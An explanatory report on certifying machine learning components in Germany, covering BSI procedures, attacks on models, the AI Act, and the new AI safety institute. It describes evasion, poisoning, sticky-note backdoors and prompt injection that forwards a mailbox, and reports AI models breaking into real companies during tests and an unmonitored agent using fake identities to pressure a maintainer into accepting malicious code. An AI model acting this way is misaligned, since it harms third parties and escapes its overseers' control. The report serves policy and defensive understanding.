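# Security certification of machine learning components and the role of the German Federal Office for Information Security (BSI)

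## What it means to certify a machine learning component

In information security, certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. The body issues it after an evaluation, usually by a specialised laboratory, and buyers can rely on that evaluation instead of repeating it. In Germany, the national cybersecurity agency, the Federal Office for Information Security (Bundesamt für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik, BSI), certifies products including smartcards, operating systems, smart electricity meters and digital tachographs.

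A machine learning component is a part of a product or service whose behaviour is learned from data rather than written as rules by a programmer. It comprises the trained model and the processing of its inputs and outputs. One example is the software that recognises traffic signs in a car's camera images. A wrong output can injure someone, so it is natural to want the same assurance for such a component as for a smartcard. The procedure for giving that assurance is old and well defined, but how a laboratory should evaluate a trained model is much less settled.

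### Who takes part

In April 2026 the BSI, as certification body, certified version CC 1.0.2 of the L4Re Secure Separation Kernel, an operating-system core that keeps the programs on one computer apart from each other. The applicant was the kernel's maker, Kernkonzept, which calls the certificate one of the first that the BSI issued under EUCC. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) set up this EU-wide cybersecurity certification scheme on the basis of the Common Criteria, an international standard for security evaluation. The certificate database sec-certs lists atsec information security as the testing laboratory and 15 April 2031 as the expiry date. The customer is anyone who builds the kernel into a system and wants to know what the certificate is worth.

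The BSI's *Verfahrensbeschreibung zur Zertifizierung von Produkten* (2020) describes how these parties work together to certify a product. That edition predates EUCC, so details may have changed, but the Kernkonzept certificate shows the same division of labour. The applicant, a manufacturer or distributor, signs a contract with a laboratory that the BSI has recognised for the relevant kind of test, and applies to the BSI. It then hands over the product and the required documents and, where necessary, trains the evaluators in how the product works. The laboratory tests the product and writes up the results. BSI staff accompany every evaluation, reviewing the results, raising open points and demanding more evidence where they find gaps. The applicant may repair the product until the evaluation phase ends. The BSI alone accepts the final test report and decides whether to issue the certificate.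 Germany's interior ministry can block a certificate if it finds that overriding public interests, particularly security policy, stand against it.

The applicant chooses and pays the laboratory, which creates a conflict of interest. The rules bar anyone who developed the product, or who advised the applicant on it, from evaluating it, and the BSI monitors the laboratories. According to the BSI's *Certification* page, its staff also compare each evaluation with those from other procedures before they approve the test report. This comparison works well for smartcards when dozens have gone through the same tests, but it is less useful for machine learning components, which few laboratories have evaluated so far.

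A BSI certificate applies to one version of a product, for a limited time, under the conditions of use in the certification report. The BSI expects customers to include those conditions in their own risk management and advises them to get regular renewals from the manufacturer. The certificate confirms only specific properties, which, according to the BSI's *Certification of products* page, are set out in a technical guideline, a protection profile (requirements for a whole product type) or a security target (requirements for one product). For example, a certificate for how a kernel separates programs is no evidence about the kernel's other properties.

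### Four meanings of "certified"

Documents about AI use "certified" and related words for at least four different things, and a buyer who confuses them can end up with the wrong assurance. The kernel's certificate is certification in the strict sense, because an authorised body examined the evidence, made a formal statement about a named version, and can withdraw that statement.

An attestation is an auditor's report that gives an opinion on whether a provider meets published criteria. Suppose a company offers speech recognition as a cloud service and hires an auditor to check it against the AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4), which the BSI published for cloud-based AI services. The company's customers can then read the auditor's findings and opinion. The BSI wrote the criteria but made no decision about this company, so advertising the service as "BSI-certified" would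 be false.

Conformity assessment is the procedure by which a provider shows, alone or with an outside body, that a product meets legal requirements. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a system that ranks job applicants must complete this assessment before selling it but may do the checking itself. The provider can therefore issue a declaration of conformity without any outsider having examined the model.

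Certified robustness, finally, is a mathematical proof that a model's output stays the same for every change of the input within a stated range. A typical proof would show that, for one particular photograph of a stop sign, changing each pixel by at most two of 255 brightness steps cannot make the model output a different sign. The proof involves no authority, and it does not cover a sticker on the sign, which changes a few pixels by far more than two steps. A laboratory could use such a proof as one piece of evidence in an evaluation, which is probably where much of the confusion about the word "certified" starts.

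Even specialists use "certify" in different senses. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, three BSI researchers, write about certifying the safe and secure operation of AI in high-risk uses such as autonomous driving in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020), an early and thorough account of the problem. In their conclusion they doubt whether anyone will ever be able to "formally certify the correct operation of an arbitrary AI system", where "certify" means prove.

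### How a model is trained and used

Most of the difficulty comes from how a model is made. The developer starts with an untrained model, a collection of example data, a learning algorithm and a performance target. For a traffic-sign classifier, the examples are photographs, each labelled with the name of the sign. The model uses a long series of simple arithmetic steps to turn a photograph's pixel values into a score for each type of sign. The numbers that govern these steps, called weights, are more or less random at the start. The algorithm compares the scores with the label, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this over the whole collection many times.

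Between training rounds, the developer measures performance on validation data, adjusts settings and, if the result falls short, starts again. The final measurement uses a test set that must be independent of the training data. The model then goes into operation and produces outputs for new inputs, a process called inference. In a car, the model receives camera images, and its output may feed the software that controls speed.

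Many developers start with a pretrained model, which another organisation trained on a large general data set, and continue training it on their own examples. Many also buy data sets, rent cloud computing power and use public software frameworks. The supplier of any of these can influence the finished weights.

### Attacks on a model

An evasion attack changes the input to a finished model so that it gives a wrong or unwanted output. The attacker can use the same kind of calculation as in training, but holds the weights fixed and computes how to change each pixel to raise the score of the wrong sign. The resulting picture often looks unaltered to a person. An attacker who has the model's weights can compute this directly. An attacker without them can train a substitute on similar data, if possible with labels obtained by querying the target, and attack the substitute. Inputs that fool the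 substitute often fool the original too, a property called transferability. Berghoff and colleagues point out that attacks on real objects take much more effort than attacks on image files, because viewing angle, dirt on the lens and temperature interfere, but they cite several groups that have succeeded.

Data poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker changes the training data so that the resulting model behaves as he wishes. A crude attack lowers overall accuracy, and the developer notices this in testing. If the attacker corrupts only the images of stop signs, the errors affect a small fraction of the test set and may not be noticeable in the average accuracy.

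Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. In an example from Berghoff and colleagues, an attacker adds photographs of stop signs with a yellow sticky note on them to the training data and labels them as speed limit 100. The trained model then classifies ordinary stop signs correctly but classifies those with the note as speed limit 100. Testing does not reveal this, since ordinary test photographs contain no sticky notes. Someone with access to a finished model can also retrain it to contain a backdoor, without ever having the original training data. Insiders can get such access most easily. This leaves a gap in ordinary certification, because the BSI treats the trustworthiness of the manufacturer's staff as a prerequisite for product certification but states that it cannot verify this.

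Extraction attacks reveal confidential information. An attacker who can send many queries to a model can use the answers to train a copy, which is valuable in itself and can also stand in for the original when preparing an evasion attack. Other extraction attacks recover training data, such as the patient records used to train a medical model. Berghoff and colleagues largely left this class aside because, in the image-recognition uses that interested them, a wrong output does more harm than a leak.

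Prompt injection concerns language models and came to prominence only after their article. A language model receives both its operator's instructions and the material it works on as text, so an attacker can hide instructions in a web page or an e-mail, and the model may carry them out. For example, an e-mail sent to an assistant that summarises incoming mail could contain an instruction to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger. This attack does not apply to a traffic-sign classifier, which takes no instructions. An evaluator therefore has to begin by establishing what inputs a component takes and who can tamper with them.

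### Why methods for ordinary software fit badly

The BSI acknowledges on its *Artificial Intelligence* page that existing standards for conventional IT systems cannot be transferred directly to modern AI systems. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023), an assessment catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, explains that AI systems differ because they learn their behaviour from large volumes of data, and no fixed rules determine it in advance.

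A smartcard evaluator can check a requirement such as "after three wrong PINs the card locks". Nobody can write an equivalent requirement for recognising stop signs, because nobody can list, in pixel values, every picture that should count as a stop sign. Labelled examples have to serve as the specification instead, and they do so imperfectly. Berghoff and colleagues cite data sets in which up to 30% of the labels are wrong. The examples also cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 1,204,224 bits, so there are 2^1,204,224 possible pictures.

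No one tests ordinary software on every input either, but its code shows which inputs take the same path through the program, so one test can represent many inputs. Neural networks allow hardly any such inference, because two pictures that look identical to a person can get different outputs.

Testing a model therefore yields a statistic. If a classifier gets 9,950 of 10,000 test photographs right, 99.5% is a fair estimate of its accuracy on similar photographs. It does not estimate what an attacker can achieve, because an attacker does not choose photographs at random. Berghoff and colleagues stress that inputs that fool a model rarely turn up by chance, but someone who searches for them can find them efficiently. A model can also score well for the wrong reasons. In one case they describe, the training pictures of yield signs carried a photo agency's tag, and the model had come to rely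 on the tag.

The driving test has been suggested as a possible model for certification. Passing it does not guarantee that a person will never break a traffic rule, but it enforces a minimum standard, and society accepts the remaining risk. The comparison works reasonably well for errors caused by rain or dirty signs. I would not extend it to attacks, since nobody can place a sticker on a road sign that reliably makes licensed drivers misread it.

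Reading the code, a mainstay of software evaluation, reveals little about a neural network, because the code performs the same arithmetic whatever the weights are. It can be identical in a clean model and in one with a backdoor. The difference lies in the weights, but VGG-16, a widely used image-recognition network, has about 135 million of them, and no person can tell from reading them what the network will do. Berghoff and colleagues conclude that attacks on a model show up essentially only in its wrong outputs. Explanation methods, which mark the parts of a picture that contributed most to an output, can help. In the researchers' own illustration, such a method exposes the manipulated stop signs as an odd cluster. But attackers can manipulate the explanations as well. The BSI returned to the subject in a 2025 white paper on the limits of such methods for assessment procedures.

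Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by using a model that a person can read, such as a decision tree or rule list. Berghoff and colleagues report that these models do better than neural networks in most cases on data in tables, as in health care or finance. They found no readable model that could compete on images and speech.

Retraining makes it difficult to keep a certificate current. When ordinary software is corrected, the evaluator can compare the two versions and concentrate on the changed lines. Retraining can shift every weight a little, and no list of changes shows the evaluator which behaviour is still the same. The BSI's 2020 procedure lets a certificate carry over to a new version if the changes are small and irrelevant to security, and otherwise requires a new certification. It is hard to show that a retrained model meets these conditions without repeating much of the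 evaluation. Berghoff and colleagues found the problem most severe for models that keep training on fresh data during operation, because robustness results for one version may soon be obsolete. They proposed repeating the evaluation at regular checkpoints, but warned that the cost could be high.

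## What the BSI does in AI security and what other bodies do

There is still no agreed way to evaluate a trained model, so much depends on which authorities write the tests and judge the results. In Germany, the BSI has done this work longest. Since the summer of 2026 it has shared the work with the Federal Network Agency (the regulator for energy, telecommunications, post and railways) and a new AI institute that the two agencies are building together.

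### The BSI's mandate

The BSI is a federal authority under the interior ministry. Its powers come from the BSI Act (BSI-Gesetz), whose current version took effect in December 2025. The act allows the BSI to issue certificates and the interior ministry to veto them, and the BSI Certification and Recognition Ordinance (BSI-Zertifizierungs- und -Anerkennungsverordnung) adds the procedural details.

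A laboratory seeking BSI recognition under the same rules applies for a particular field and must show that its staff are competent and independent of the manufacturers. Recognition for smartcards does not prove that the staff know how to attack a neural network, so the maker of a machine learning component should also ask a laboratory about its experience with models.

The BSI also writes technical guidelines and certifies products against them. It writes criteria catalogues such as AIC4, which private auditors apply. Staff in its AI centre are the federal government's central contact for questions about AI, and the agency publishes non-binding recommendations for companies and consumers.

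EU law has also given the BSI supervisory duties. The BSI is Germany's national cybersecurity certification authority under the Cybersecurity Act of 2019. It issues certificates at the higher of EUCC's two assurance levels, or authorises another body to issue them, and it checks that certificate holders and laboratories follow the rules. The act requires national authorities to keep issuing and supervising strictly separate. The BSI also supervises companies in sectors such as energy and health under NIS2, an EU cybersecurity directive, and can order them to fix weaknesses. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements and requires each country to name a market surveillance authority, which checks products already on sale. Germany had not yet named one when its AI law appeared in July 2026, and that law gives the BSI some of the authority's tasks in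 the meantime.

### AI work since 2019

In 2019 the BSI set up its Centre of Excellence for Artificial Intelligence, which coordinates the development of the criteria, methods and tools needed to certify AI systems. AIC4 was an early result. Since mid-2019 the BSI has also worked with the TÜV association, the umbrella body of Germany's technical inspection companies, on requirements for AI in transport. The two hold a yearly workshop with the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute, where experts assess how far AI systems in critical uses can be audited. The results were published in two white papers, in 2021 and 2022.

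Much of the BSI's other output is guidance. It has published a developers' guide to attacks on AI, a regularly updated overview of the risks of generative models and, with its French counterpart ANSSI, recommendations on AI programming assistants. *Internationale Kooperationen bei KI zur Bewältigung gemeinsamer Aufgaben* (Kühn, 2025), a talk by one of the BSI's AI specialists, lists guidelines on developing secure AI systems (2023) and on using AI (2024) among the agency's international work.

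A BSI team used AI methods to win two disciplines of a contest at the Conference on Cryptographic Hardware and Embedded Systems in 2018, and the whole contest in 2020. Evaluators need this kind of attack skill, although the contest targets were cryptographic implementations, not machine learning models. As of 2025, the BSI's overview of its AI activities listed criteria, studies and guides, but no certificate for a machine learning component.

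### Who enforces the AI Act in Germany

The German law that implements the EU's AI Act has been in force since 29 July 2026. On that day the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026) announced its new role as market surveillance authority, single point of contact and complaints office for the act. The law, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), makes the agency responsible wherever no other authority is. The financial supervisor BaFin covers AI directly connected with regulated financial business. Authorities that already supervise a type of product, such as medical devices, remain responsible when the product contains AI. For some sensitive uses, including law enforcement, border control and the courts, the law creates an independent chamber inside the Federal Network Agency, made up of the agency's president and vice-presidents.

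The BSI has no general power under this law to take an AI system off the market. It helps with the cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems, as a stand-in until Germany names its authority for the Cyber Resilience Act. If BSI staff suspect, for example, that applicants can steer a system for ranking job applications by hiding text in a CV, they must inform the Federal Network Agency, which examines whether to act and reports the result to the BSI. The two agencies also write joint rules for checking the cybersecurity of high-risk systems, which could matter more in the long run than any single case. BaFin writes its own rules for financial firms, with the agreement of both agencies. The BSI also works on the European standards and guidelines for the cybersecurity requirements.

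The BSI is also the interim notifying authority for testing companies that want to carry out conformity assessments of biometric systems, such as face recognition. Germany's national accreditation body, the Deutsche Akkreditierungsstelle, assesses and monitors these companies. The BSI then grants them the right to do the assessments and reports them to the European Commission and the other member states, any of which may object.

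In its bill, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (Bundesregierung, 2026), the government estimated that this work would require 13 additional posts at the BSI and 43 at the Federal Network Agency, about ten of them for support functions. It left the funding details to later budget rounds. Thirteen people can draft test rules but could hardly examine a large share of the high-risk systems on the market, so most of the testing will fall to manufacturers and the companies they hire.

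### AISI Deutschland

According to Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to found an AI institute. Chancellor Friedrich Merz chairs the council, which includes members of the government and representatives of the security agencies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Germany had promised to support such institutes. The debate became urgent in 2026 with Mythos, a model from the US company Anthropic that can find vulnerabilities in operating systems. According to Newswav's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*, the German government at first had no access to the model, and the BSI had until then led the government's work on AI security.

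The institute, AISI Deutschland, began work in Berlin on 31 August 2026. For now it has no organisation of its own, and the BSI and the Federal Network Agency form its core. According to the news agency dpa-AFX, the BSI handles security, meaning the protection of an AI system and its data from attack and misuse. The Federal Network Agency handles safety, which concerns unintended faults, such as an autonomous car recognising an obstacle too late or a medical AI missing a tumour on an X-ray.

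Some recent incidents are hard to place in this scheme. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had to admit that their models had broken into the computer systems of real companies during tests. OpenAI's case involved Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models and data. For the victim this was a cyberattack, and investigating it takes the skills of a cybersecurity agency. By the definitions above, however, it looks like a safety matter, because nobody had attacked the AI system and the developers had not planned the break-ins. The BSI examined the Hugging Face incident, according to mobiFlip's *Bundesregierung*, an October report on the government's answers to parliamentary questions. That seems the right choice, but it was based on the agency's expertise rather than on the definitions.

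The definition classifies cases by cause, which an investigator may learn only at the end. An AI agent that breaks into a company unprompted is a safety case, but if an outsider steered it by prompt injection, it is a security case. The traces on the victim's computers may look identical in both cases. The same problem arises with simpler components. A traffic-sign classifier can fail because of dirt on a sign or because of paint that an attacker applied, and a laboratory would use much the same equipment and photographs to test both. The BSI's own research on traffic signs has long included bad weather, dirt and damaged cameras, all of which now count as safety. The division can work as a rule for which agency responds first, provided that either agency can bring in the other at once.

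"Safety" also has a wider meaning than the examples of cars and X-rays suggest. In the June report carried by Newswav, it means ensuring that models do not become dangerous for humanity. The Federal Network Agency's experience as a market regulator does not obviously prepare it to test whether a model could escape human control, which has little in common with checking a model's error rate on X-rays.

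### What the institute can and cannot do

The institute will advise the government, assess the opportunities and risks of AI models for Germany, and work with partners abroad on common standards. According to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei et al., 2026), a critique by legal scholars, the BSI has expressly ruled out regulatory or market surveillance work for the institute, which therefore has no power to make a developer hand over a model or delay a release. Certifying products is not among its announced tasks either, so the maker of a machine learning component still has to go to a laboratory and the BSI for certification.

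The institute's scope is less clear. The council's decision seems to have mainly concerned cybersecurity, whereas the digital ministry plans a second phase with more subjects and more capacity. Pralle and colleagues argue that the institute should examine more than the large general-purpose models that the AI Act classes as a systemic risk, because a specialised model trained on genomes might help someone design a dangerous pathogen. But they warn that defining its scope too broadly would overstretch the staff.

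Staffing depends on the legal form, which the government had not chosen by July 2026. The digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, wants world-class experts, but federally funded bodies may not pay their staff better than comparable federal employees. Pralle and colleagues favour a limited company owned by the federal government, and point to SPRIND, the federal agency for disruptive innovation, which has this form. A 2023 law lets SPRIND decide for itself to pay more where there are compelling reasons, and manage 30% of its yearly federal allocation flexibly across budget years. They stress that these freedoms come from that special law, so a company without one would gain much less.

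The institute will see only the models that companies choose to show it. According to mobiFlip, the BSI was in contact with Anthropic about Mythos in October 2026 but had not yet run its own tests on it.

### Who should test AI, and with what powers

In *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), Germany's digital industry association Bitkom proposes an institute without legal powers, modelled on Britain's AI Security Institute, which has more than 250 staff. Under its proposal, the German institute would study threats to national security, such as offensive hacking, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation, and leave labour law, data protection and ethics to others. Bitkom asks for at least €100 million for the first two years and at least €75 million a year after that, but wants the money released only as top specialists join. It argues that a reputation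 for excellent research persuades developers to give the British institute unreleased models voluntarily. Bitkom's members include nearly all of the industry's global players, so companies whose models the institute would test have probably had a say in this position. The argument about access is still plausible, because Britain did get access without a law requiring it.

In October 2026, BSI president Claudia Plattner accused all the large AI providers, American and Chinese, of not taking security seriously, as dpa-AFX reported from her interview with the magazine *Der Spiegel*. She called for regulation that goes beyond voluntary commitments and for a body that checks compliance. The BSI would be a natural candidate for that role. Plattner wants the rules to start from technical questions about each autonomous AI agent, such as who owns it, who gave it its task and what it may do. German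 rules alone would address only part of the problem, since the European Commission's AI Office supervises how providers of general-purpose models meet their duties under the AI Act.

According to dts Nachrichtenagentur's *TÜV will Pflichtprüfung für KI-Sprachmodelle* (2026), Franziska Weindauer, head of the TÜV AI.Lab, called for compulsory outside testing and approval of new chatbots before release. She considers it insufficient to involve testers only during development, and she urged the government to settle AISI Deutschland's unclear structure quickly. *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten*, a joint white paper by the lab and the TÜV-Verband, also calls for more testing expertise and an internationally binding framework. Dirk Stenkamp, president of the TÜV-Verband, argues that many companies cannot build up the expertise to judge a model's security themselves. A survey of 505 companies supports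 him to some extent, since only 11% had special procedures for AI attacks, according to cash.ch's *Deutsche Firmen zumeist nicht speziell für KI-Angriffe gewappnet*.

The TÜV companies make money from inspections, so compulsory approval would bring them business. A more serious difficulty is that a compulsory test needs a pass mark. Brakes have one, but there is no agreed test for a chatbot's resistance to prompt injection, and a legal duty introduced now might give weak tests official approval.

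In *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, Wählisch (2026) asks what happens after the institute finds a serious danger. Wählisch, who teaches international relations at the University of Birmingham, notes that Britain's institute cannot necessarily make a company strengthen its safeguards. Companies can also cite government testing in their own reports without disclosing what the testers found, so customers should not treat such testing as certification. Wählisch wants Germany to decide in advance which authority can demand corrections and when the BSI, the Federal Network Agency or the European AI Office must step in. He also wants the institute itself to face scrutiny. In July 2026, an agent under evaluation at the British institute tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, using invented identities to pressure a maintainer. The British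 institute had given the agent internet access and was not actively monitoring it.

Pralle and colleagues see a danger in the closeness to regulators that Wählisch's plan needs. The Federal Network Agency enforces the AI Act and the BSI has its own enforcement powers, yet both are at the core of an institute that depends on confidential access. A developer might fear that the Federal Network Agency would use what it learned there to ask the European Commission to act against the company. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute share with the two agencies only general findings that do not concern a particular developer.

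That would reassure developers, but a general finding is of little use to an authority that must get a particular model repaired. A workable compromise would be a published threshold above which the institute must inform a named authority, for example when a released model can break into critical infrastructure. Below that threshold, the institute would keep a developer's information confidential. Some developers might still refuse access, but they would know the terms beforehand. This arrangement seems unlikely to work while the same two agencies staff the institute and receive its warnings.

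### Should one agency write criteria, certify and advise?

In most schemes the BSI shares the work with outside laboratories, which test the products, and private auditors, who apply AIC4. The BSI's roles overlap most when it certifies a product against one of its own technical guidelines, because it both writes the requirements and issues the certificate.

There are good reasons for the same agency to write the criteria and certify against them. Laboratories and manufacturers bring certifiers the cases that the criteria do not cover, so certifiers see where the criteria fail and can correct the next edition. Few people understand both attacks on models and formal evaluation, and two German agencies would compete for them.

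The objection to the BSI certifying products against its own criteria is that an agency is a poor judge of criteria it wrote. If an attacker breaks a certified product through a gap in the requirements, the BSI has to admit its own mistake as well as withdraw the certificate. A weak criterion for machine learning components could stay in use for years because so few evaluations have tested any criterion. The BSI could reduce this risk by letting outside researchers attack draft criteria before it certifies anything against them. The Cybersecurity Act already provides for authorities from other member states to review national certification authorities, but a review of procedures may not reveal that a robustness test is too easy.

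Advice causes less trouble as long as it is public and general. The rule that a product's advisers may not evaluate it makes sense for the BSI's own staff too. Advice to government is more delicate, because the BSI answers to the interior ministry, which is also responsible for police and domestic intelligence services that may want to exploit weaknesses in products. Buyers cannot check whether such interests influenced a decision, which is a reason to read the certification report as well as the certificate.

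## Choosing between a certificate, an audit report and a legal conformity assessment

The maker of a machine learning component can obtain outside evidence about it in several ways, and the law may also require a conformity assessment. The routes differ most in what the assessor examines, which may be one version of a product, a running service, an organisation's procedures or a system's compliance with a law.

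| Route | Subject | Assessor | Validity | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSI or EU product certificate (Common Criteria, EUCC) | One version of a product, against its security target | Laboratory; the BSI or another certification body decides | Under EUCC, normally up to 5 years | Can support a presumption of compliance with the AI Act's cybersecurity rules, as far as its scope reaches |
| BSI accelerated certification (BSZ) | The manufacturer's security claims for one product | Laboratory, in a fixed time; the BSI decides | Limited; see the certificate | Permitted for some critical telecoms components; France recognises most certificates |
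| Certificate against a BSI technical guideline | One version and configuration | Laboratory; the BSI confirms | Limited; see the certificate | Compulsory for some products, such as security modules in cash registers |
| Audit report against a criteria catalogue (AIC4) | A cloud service and its provider's controls | Auditor hired by the provider | Covers a stated day or past period | None of its own; customers can require it by contract |
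| Private certificate (such as the TÜV programme) | An AI system in a particular use | Private testing company | Set by the certifier | None of its own |
| Management-system certificate (ISO/IEC 42001) | How an organisation manages its AI work | Private certification body | Usually 3 years, with yearly audits | None of its own |
| AI Act conformity assessment | A high-risk system, against the act's requirements | The provider alone, or a notified body | Until a substantial modification; a notified body's certificate at most 4 or 5 years | Condition for selling the system in the EU once the duties apply |

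### What the assessors examine

EUCC involves the closest examination, and the European Commission excludes self-assessment from the scheme. According to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, certification bodies have been able to issue EUCC certificates since February 2025. A certificate's level depends on how thoroughly the laboratory searched for exploitable weaknesses, on a scale from 1 to 5. Steps 1 and 2 count as "substantial" and steps 3 to 5 as "high".

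For a classifier, step 3 is available, but steps 4 and 5 are probably out of reach for now because they normally require an evaluation method written for the type of product. The 2024 regulation names two families with established methods: smartcards and similar devices, and hardware in a protective casing, such as payment terminals. For a product outside these families and without a suitable protection profile, the national authority would have to approve a method for the individual case, which the regulation allows only exceptionally.

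EUCC is also poorly suited to components that are retrained. A manufacturer may sell products with reference to the certificate only if they are "strictly identical" to the certified one, and a classifier with newly trained weights no longer meets that condition.

The accelerated certification requires less paperwork and is easier to plan. The BSI's *Beschleunigte Sicherheitszertifizierung (BSZ)* page explains that the laboratory works to a fixed time under the European standard EN 17640 and concentrates on the greatest risks. The scheme is open to networked devices in general, connectors for the German health sector's data network and components that work with smart meters. A networked camera with a built-in classifier might qualify. A fixed time suits a search for known weaknesses in a network device, but it may be too short for testing attacks on a model, where failing to find a weakness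 is little evidence that none exists. The BSI and France's ANSSI recognise each other's certificates with some exceptions. Their agreement was initially for two years, so a manufacturer who wants to sell in France should check that it is still in force.

The BSI can certify a product against a technical guideline only if it has written one for that kind of product. For example, the BSI (2024) certified cryptovision TSE v2.1, a security module that protects the records of electronic cash registers from tampering. The laboratory tested the module against a guideline that has its own test specification. The certificate is valid until November 2032, but it covers only the version and configuration in the conformity report. Such certificates can be legally required, as German tax law does for the security modules in most electronic cash registers. Before a machine learning model could be certified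 this way, someone would have to write tests that two laboratories could run with the same result.

An AIC4 audit examines a cloud service, including how its provider trains, monitors and protects the model. According to the audit firm KPMG, which sells such audits, the provider first needs a valid attestation under C5, the BSI's general catalogue for cloud security. KPMG uses the term "AIC4 certification", although the result is an attestation. Its page also gives August 2026 as the date from which the AI Act applies in full, which is no longer true.

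ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for managing AI within an organisation. An auditor checks whether a company has procedures for assessing risks, assigning responsibility and correcting mistakes. Certificates for management systems usually run for three years, with yearly surveillance audits and a new audit at the end, like the one that CIS (2026), an Austrian certifier, issued for information security. The certificate covers the company that made a classifier, and the auditor does not have to check whether a sticker can fool the classifier itself.

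### Whether a certificate covers the model

A certificate for a product that contains a model does not necessarily cover the model. For example, a laboratory evaluating a doorbell with face recognition for a BSZ certificate may confirm that the doorbell encrypts its connection and rejects forged updates, without testing it with manipulated photographs of faces. Under EUCC, the certificate or the certification report must state whether certification covers the whole product or only parts of it.

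The BSI's 2025 overview listed no certificate for a machine learning component, but a certified product may still contain one. BSI's *Current certificates according to fixed-time cybersecurity certification (BSZ)*, from the same year, includes network gateways and a connector for the health network. A buyer cannot tell from such names whether a product contains a model and has to look at the claims. A useful claim about a traffic-sign classifier would describe the attacker and the result. An example is that an attacker with the weights and a week of computing time cannot make a printed sticker of a given size that changes the output in more than 2% of test photographs. If a seller calls a model certified but cannot produce such a claim, the certificate probably covers something else.

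### Article 15 and who checks compliance

The AI Act's detailed requirements apply to high-risk systems. Some are high-risk because Annex III of the act lists their use, such as ranking job applicants or deciding on public benefits. Others are safety components of products, such as medical devices, for which EU product law requires an outside assessment.

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout its life. The system must withstand attempts by outsiders to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. The article lists data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pretrained components), inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to such attacks.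 The article does not name prompt injection, although an instruction hidden in an e-mail is arguably an input designed to make the model err.

The article sets no numerical threshold, so a provider whose classifier fails on 5% of attacked photographs cannot tell from the law whether that is acceptable. The EU relies on standards to fill this gap.

Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, the provider checks its own system for most uses in Annex III, a procedure called internal control. A provider of a biometric system may choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body, an officially designated outside assessor, only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Harmonised standards are European standards whose references the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal. Otherwise a notified body must take part. *AI Conformity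 assessment framework*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN, describes a planned standard, prEN 18285, that sets out the procedures for both routes. Providers of systems that are not high-risk can use the standard voluntarily.

AI in a medical device goes through the procedure in medical device law, and the assessor checks the AI Act's requirements at the same time. Some product laws let a manufacturer do without an outside assessor if it follows harmonised standards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, confirms that the manufacturer keeps this option when it adds a high-risk AI component, provided it also applies harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

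Finished standards will therefore reduce outside checking of biometric systems and some products. If the cybersecurity standard turns out to be weak, there will often be no notified body involved that could detect the weakness.

If a notified body takes part, the manufacturer should check what it may assess. Since July 2026, member states have had to describe each body's remit with a list of codes for types of AI system and their underlying technologies. Bodies that already assess products under other EU laws may check the AI requirements for a transitional period if their independence and competence have been assessed. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

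### The new dates

The omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most high-risk duties were due to start. It moved the duties for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to its recitals, the duties were postponed because the standards and the national authorities were late. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, advises readers to recheck any guidance from before 27 July 2026.

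If a system was on the market before these dates, its provider may sell further units of the same type and model without a new assessment as long as the design stays the same. All the duties apply after a significant design change. A provider who retrains every year would need legal advice before relying on this exemption.

Articles 15 and 43 of the AI Act do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own approval systems. The omnibus added machinery to this group. The EU intends to write corresponding requirements into the laws for these products, and those for machinery must apply by 2 August 2028.

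### Shortcuts through other EU laws

Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, authorities must presume that a high-risk system meets Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it holds a certificate under an EU cybersecurity scheme whose reference has been published in the Official Journal. The presumption applies only to the requirements that the certificate covers. For example, a certificate for the way a device stores its keys would not support any presumption about data poisoning.

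The omnibus added a similar link to the Cyber Resilience Act. Under the new Article 42(3), a high-risk system that also falls under that act counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it fulfils the conditions in Article 12(1) of the Cyber Resilience Act. The recitals limit this effect to requirements that the manufacturer's EU declaration of conformity covers, and state that the relationship between the two laws has not changed. This suggests that encrypted updates and a process for handling vulnerabilities are not enough if nobody has tested the model, although Article 42(3) alone could be read that way. A careful manufacturer will therefore address the attacks in Article 15 explicitly in its declaration.

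The Cyber Resilience Act's main duties start on 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's duties for Annex III systems. Manufacturers subject to both laws can save work by preparing one set of evidence.

### The state of the standards

The European standard that should make Article 15 testable is still a draft. DIN (2026) published prEN 18282, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, on 15 May 2026 and took comments until 15 July. The draft's abstract lists the attacks named in Article 15 almost word for word. According to the abstract, the standard will provide objective criteria. The draft does not cover conventional cybersecurity, so a manufacturer will need other standards for the rest of its product.

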